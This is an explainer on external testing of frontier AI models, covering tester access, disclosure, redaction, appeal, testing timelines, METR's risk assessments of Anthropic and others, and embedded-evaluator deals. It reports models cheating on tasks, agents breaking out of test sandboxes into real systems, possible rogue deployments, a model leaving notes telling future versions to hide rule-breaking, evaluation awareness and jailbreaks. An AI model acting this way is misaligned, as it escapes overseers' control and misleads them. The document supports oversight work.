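# External Testing of Frontier AI Models: Verification, Disclosure and Appeal

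## How a model is tested and who decides on its release

In external testing of a frontier AI model, people outside the company that made the model examine it or the company's safety practices. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. External testers include nonprofits such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which studies biological risk. Two government units, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models. External testers' findings can inform a deployment decision, meaning a decision to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or to use it inside the company.

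Developers make most release decisions themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. A government can delay or forbid a release where a law gives it that power. A court can suspend or annul the government's order, though judges usually decide whether the order was lawful and leave others to assess the model's danger. External testers supply evidence but have none of these powers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, AISI considered the science too new for a test to certify a model as safe.

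### When outsiders can test

Outside testing can start during training. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposes that outsiders study smaller, similar models to predict what a large one will do, then test the large one at intervals to check whether the developer's safety measures are still adequate for its capabilities. Developers already make decisions at this stage. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used the time to isolate its training systems better.

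The next chance to test a model comes before the developer's own staff use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025, explains why testing a powerful model just before release is too late. By then, thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model in secret, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended while it works on the company's systems. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense, by contrast, because the main danger is to the people who will drive it. OpenAI has since added a check before wide internal use, which it sets and controls itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

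Most outside testing still takes place in the days or weeks before public release. Testing after release matters because a model's abilities can grow without retraining, for instance when the developer connects it to new tools or users find new ways to prompt it. AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and, according to OpenAI, continue from one model to the next regardless of launch dates. But testers who have only the public product may struggle to tell what they are measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent groups tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's filters refused some prompts and sent others to a weaker model. A low score could therefore have resulted from the refusals, the weaker model or Claude Fable 5 itself.

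### What outsiders do

A capability test measures what a model can do. AISI's range runs from automatically graded question sets to human uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests cover many subjects quickly, but AISI warned against drawing strong claims from them alone. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is an attack on the safeguards. The tester looks for a jailbreak, a way of putting requests that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. (AISI also uses "red teaming" for experts' open-ended probing of capabilities.)

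An outsider can also review the developer's own risk report and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, as METR (2026) did with Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. An audit requires either a stated standard to judge the developer against or specific claims by the developer to check.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. The most familiar is independent evaluation, in which an outside laboratory applies its own methods to an early version of a model. The second is methodology review, in which outsiders examine OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to test how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. OpenAI changed its final procedure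 on the reviewers' advice and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt. The third form is expert probing. Biologists, for example, tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, and scored how much it would help a novice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts assessments by purpose in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, which takes time, computing power and a nearly identical model. They may review the design of the tests, but will miss errors that appear only when the tests run. Or they may review the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion, but they then see the safeguards as documented and may miss how they perform under stress. Robustness assessments include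 adversarial testing and open-ended assessment by the outsider's own methods, both of which depend heavily on the tester's skill. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. An outsider in that role is helping with the assessment more than checking it, so a developer's statement that outsiders took part in testing does not show whether anyone verified its claims.

### What access lets a tester conclude

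*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access, using definitions from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The developer may also supply a helpful-only version of the model. A dangerous answer proves that the model can produce one, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a popular product would produce it regularly.

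Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets a tester estimate how often rare behaviour would occur without waiting for it to appear. It can also let the tester fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own data, which gives a better upper bound on what a determined misuser could extract. With white-box access, the tester can read and alter the model's internal states and can find dangerous behaviour that prompts alone never reveal. This supports the most confident conclusions, though even then, failing to find a capability does not prove that it is absent. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaking the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site.

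Some evidence lies outside the model itself, in source code, training data and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits, calls access to these "outside-the-box" access, and describes every kind of access outsiders have as dependent on the developer's discretion.

Testers with good access to a model may still be unable to measure its abilities reliably. For its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.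 It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

### The four questions

Any arrangement for outside testing has to specify who tests the model, what the developer must disclose, how the parties handle secret evidence, and how someone can contest the decision.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes in-house (first-party), contracted (second-party) and independent (third-party) evaluation. By these definitions, much of what developers call third-party testing is second-party, because the developer picks the tester and often pays. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result, which removes one pressure. Anderljung and colleagues point to another pressure, which is that whoever grants access can in practice veto the scrutiny.

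Disclosure to a tester is also different from disclosure to the public, and evidence may be secret because it is proprietary or because it is classified. A company keeps proprietary evidence, such as its training methods or filter settings, secret for commercial or security reasons, but it can share this evidence under a confidentiality agreement or publish it whenever it likes. A government keeps classified evidence secret by law for national security, and neither the developer nor the tester can release it. A developer knows its own proprietary evidence but may be unable to see classified evidence against its model. AISI, which draws on government expertise in its national-security tests, acknowledged that it was still working out how to disclose such findings to developers.

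Recourse is any means of challenging a finding or decision. The weakest form is a chance to comment on a draft, since the tester may ignore the comments. A right of reply is slightly stronger because the developer's answer appears beside the finding, but the finding stands. An appeal goes to a body that did not make the decision and can change it. A developer's contract with a tester can go further than any of these by letting the developer block publication. The terms OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to submit work for written approval before publication, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review, but noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on non-public information.

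### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days when an external tester reports that the model gives dangerous biological help. A helpful-only version answered laboratory questions about a pathogen better than most specialists did. The developer disputes the method, arguing that customers will get a version that refuses such questions and sits behind filters, and that good written answers do not show that a novice could do the work at a bench. Part of the evidence is secret, because the developer will not publish its filter settings and a government agency helped choose the questions using classified information about attempted weapons.

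The developer hired the first tester and would like a second opinion. If it also chooses the second tester, outsiders may suspect that it is looking for a more favorable result. A government unit could repeat the tests and read the classified material, if it has staff available.

Disclosure can settle half of the dispute, because a tester who is given the customer version, with filters on and off, can measure what a user would actually obtain. The objection about laboratory work is harder to answer because it requires a study with human participants. AISI said its standard tests take one to two weeks and its most intensive ones, which can include such studies, take several weeks. Ten days might be enough time to attack the safeguards but not to measure what a novice can do with the model.

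The filter settings are fairly easy to keep secret, because the tester can inspect them at the developer's office and publish a conclusion without the numbers. The classified material is harder to handle, because the developer wants to argue that the questions were unrepresentative and cannot do so without knowing why the agency chose them. Employees with security clearance could read the file, or the agency could write an unclassified summary, but either would take up some of the ten days.

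How a release decision can be contested depends on who makes it. If the developer decides to release the model, the tester can publish its objections if its contract allows, but it can appeal only if a law provides for it. If a government stops the release, the developer needs a way to appeal, perhaps to a court that must first obtain the classified file. If nobody acts by the tenth day, the model is released, so the release date favours whichever side benefits from unfinished tests.

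A similar dispute arose in April 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it concerned hacking rather than biology. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final configuration before OpenAI released the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might well work, but objected that the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they did.

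### History: testing time from 2023 to 2025, and since

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release in March 2023. Anderljung and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months and recommended at least that long for later frontier models. Developers have not followed that recommendation. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The main entries to the end of 2025 are listed below.

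| Model | Release | Outside testers | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
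| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since some count days of access and others days of work, and many developers disclosed no period at all. But the evaluations by METR and AISI were much shorter than the months of testing that GPT-4 had. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Among the METR and AISI entries, only GPT-5 comes close to that. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. They also warned that long windows can delay a release and may leave the tester with a version that the developer has since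 changed. AISI dealt with the shortage of time by designing its experiments and drafting its reports before the model arrived.

The testing periods disclosed in early 2026 were no longer than earlier ones. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that February. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive scheming, declined to give a formal assessment of the model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 over eight days in April.

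Since then, who gets access to models has changed more visibly than how long they have it. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff. AISI's access has become less secure. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 in advance, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described September reports that AISI would have to wait for American testing of both companies' next models.

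## METR's risk assessment of four developers in early 2026

In February 2026 METR began assessing four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than a particular model awaiting release. It examined the AI agents that the companies' own staff were already using. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, for instance by writing and running code. METR published the results in May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers 16 February to 16 March.

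### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR added its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and a set of incidents, some of which the companies had reported to METR in private. In a separate collaboration, a METR researcher had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. METR had to take the companies' word on some points, such as that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

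METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. No company could dictate METR's conclusions or veto the public report, although some companies had a veto under earlier contracts with METR.

METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have protected it from a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected larger and more durable rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

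### Why METR assessed companies at intervals

METR argued in 2025 that a test just before release comes too late to catch dangers inside the company. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, adds that a test of the model alone leaves out the company's security. Whether an agent can do harm depends partly on the permissions staff give it and on who is watching, so the same model could be safe at one company and dangerous at another. If a developer uses a model internally but never releases it, a test triggered by release never happens. For misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, METR considers repeated assessments of a company much more promising than single assessments at release.

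Periodic assessment has drawbacks. METR published its conclusions two months after the assessment window closed, and by then the companies could have been using better models. The pilot also wasn't tied to a release schedule, so there was no particular deployment decision for its findings to inform. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The limits METR states

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could read METR's view of it and then withdraw.

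Suppose six companies join such an assessment, and the assessor finds good monitoring at four and poor monitoring at two. If those two leave silently, the published report will show only companies that monitor their agents well, and readers cannot correct for this because they do not know that anyone left. If the assessor could announce departures, even without giving reasons, readers would know that it had vouched for only four of the six. The option to leave silently can distort a report even when nobody uses it, since an assessor who wants to keep every participant has a reason to soften its findings. METR named four participants and mentioned no departures, but its report would look the same if a fifth company had joined and silently left.

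The public report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR declared that, except where noted, it had left out nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

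METR also explained that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment, which is fairly ordinary editorial caution. Its effort not to invite comparisons between the companies was probably worse for readers, because they could not easily find out which company had the weakest safeguards. The companies also give METR model access and tokens for its wider research, so a falling-out could harm that research as well as the assessment.

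METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a courtesy and without asking for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. A company that still disagreed could publish a reply, but the pilot had no appeals process.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has examined Anthropic more often than the other three developers. It published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

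| Review | Subject | METR's conclusion | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk low | Review for confidential information; no changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low, several supporting claims weak | Veto and redaction; one minor point reworded |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low, Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Veto and redaction; no redactions |
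| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Risk low, methods questioned | Veto and redaction; no redactions |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Risk low, warning threshold plausibly crossed | Redaction; heavy in a companion report |

Anthropic wrote the first of these risk reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety policy. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft of an internal critique and samples of its test data for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive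 reasoning. A model penalised this way may learn to leave deception out of its written reasoning while behaving just as badly.

Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication. METR's draft review had raised six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version raised three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without stating them in its reasoning, though it considered this unlikely.

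The main dispute in METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions, but it remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original, which records what Anthropic changed. METR had also dropped or downgraded some objections because of private explanations that Anthropic had not put in its report, so readers have to trust METR's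 judgment of those explanations.

METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

The May review focused on a survey in which 16 Anthropic employees judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In March METR had understood that all five changed their answers. While preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote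 a second version of its review on that assumption.

The survey's larger problem, which correcting the count would not fix, was that its lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%, so sixteen such answers cannot show that the risk is very low. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

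Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, a concern METR had raised in both sabotage reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

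The November review drew on far more information. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that METR had 11 weeks with internal data, including test scores and staff interviews. METR was assessing whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Without the private version, METR could not have seen how close Anthropic's own estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the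 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of the speed-up. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

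METR's access and its freedom to publish conclusions have grown more than the public's ability to check those conclusions. Reuters reported that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access that October and cannot veto what METR finds through it. In November, METR also agreed to work inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, discusses the terms of that agreement.

### How reliable a risk assessment can be

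Even with full publication, it would be unclear whether anyone can measure these risks well enough to call them low. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's pilot, argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Companies also do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra concludes that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis they cannot see.

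In its March review, METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had caused no major incident in public use. A few weeks without a major incident are good evidence against frequent harm, but much weaker evidence against rare failures or a model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave.

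This objection applies less to the pilot. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of what models are inclined to do. It relied more on what they failed to do in practice, and found them notably weak at stealth and strategic judgment. It also limited its conclusion to a single month, and stood by that conclusion despite the pilot's limits. But this kind of argument works only while the agents remain incompetent at hiding. Once they can hide a large deployment, an assessor has to judge whether they would try, and Cotra considers the methods for judging that unsettled.

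Cotra's call for openness conflicts with McCandlish's case for redaction, because the evidence that would let other researchers test METR's reasoning might also help a competitor. As a compromise, a second outside team could read the redacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement and make its own estimate. The November findings would be a good place to try this. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Rodriguez gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

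## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee, which the companies call embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports each started from a document the company had written, whereas an embedded evaluator can start from the company's records and employees and may find problems that no report mentions.

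### The summer incidents and the September pledges

The promises followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The incidents had two causes, which SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against confusing. Some happened because a test environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet. In one of these, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of the invented target. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's internal test environment was isolated, but its models broke out and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

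Irregular, the outside security company involved in OpenAI's faulty test, had a part in the first kind of failure. It traced its customers' public disclosures to a single badly configured scenario. According to the SC Media column, a developer should be able to ask its tester, months later, whether a fault like this affected the developer's results.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Late that month both companies signed the White House Accord, whose voluntary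 commitments include outside review.

The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The negotiators also considered having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second rule would reduce leaks, but an evaluator who sees only one company cannot compare its safeguards with other companies'.

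The worry about leaks has some basis. METR, which holds confidential information from several developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

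### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms the next day, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees had received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

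METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it and METR agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic had a veto over most of METR's earlier reviews of its risk reports.

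These terms are the top tier of three, and METR is the only evaluator at that tier. At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly criticise. At the top tier, it has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Newer partners start with less access and weaker publication rights while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the job.

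SecureBio is at the lowest level. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Reuters reported that after that review, Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

In September Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would work as an embedded evaluator, testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. But in October Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early and more limited. It also told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to the company, a group that seems to include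 Faculty.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. METR takes no payment and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund evaluation, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the company plans to try different funding arrangements until then.

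The value of METR's right to publish depends heavily on what Anthropic can redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture. METR normally cannot see any of these, so redacting only these would remove very little. But Anthropic also considers information about computing power and training commercially sensitive. If the redaction categories include that information, Anthropic could remove a great deal.

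METR produced its November estimate of how much Anthropic's research had accelerated under an older agreement, so the estimate does not settle the question. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's roughly 100-page report. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could respond only by disclosing what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. METR continued this work until 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR therefore had people at Anthropic under two sets of publication terms for about two weeks.

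### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gave each organisation a specific subject to investigate, whereas Anthropic had given METR a broad view of the company.

Apollo has the largest assignment that OpenAI has described in detail. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

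- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests and adversarial attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI had already seen something similar while training GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The claim about internal use is particularly valuable because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which Apollo and OpenAI had studied together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make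 test results informative about anything outside the settings tested. Records of what models did at work avoid part of that problem.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

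Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI would also show it how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some.

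Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, by contrast, cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

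OpenAI also limits what Apollo can see. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

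Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had been ignoring monitoring alerts, for instance, Apollo could publish this only with OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

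There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule, since employees can misremember events or repeat rumours, and a formal statement from OpenAI would be better evidence than a remark in a corridor. But some of the most useful things employees know, such as pressure to skip a check before a deadline, may never appear in an official record. Written traces of them are most likely to be in OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which the evaluators cannot read. Withholding Slack access is also defensible, but together the two restrictions make it very hard to publish an employee's account of such pressure without OpenAI's agreement.

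The main differences between the two companies' arrangements are as follows.

| Term | Anthropic (METR, top tier) | OpenAI (agreements of 16 November) |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six staff for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A set subject for each evaluator |
| Internal systems | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records; no Slack |
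| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves whom Apollo interviews |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or property reasons |
| Publication | No veto | Apollo: two reports; Transluce: nothing public on internal-only models |
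| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence |
| Discussing redactions | METR can call them unjustified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
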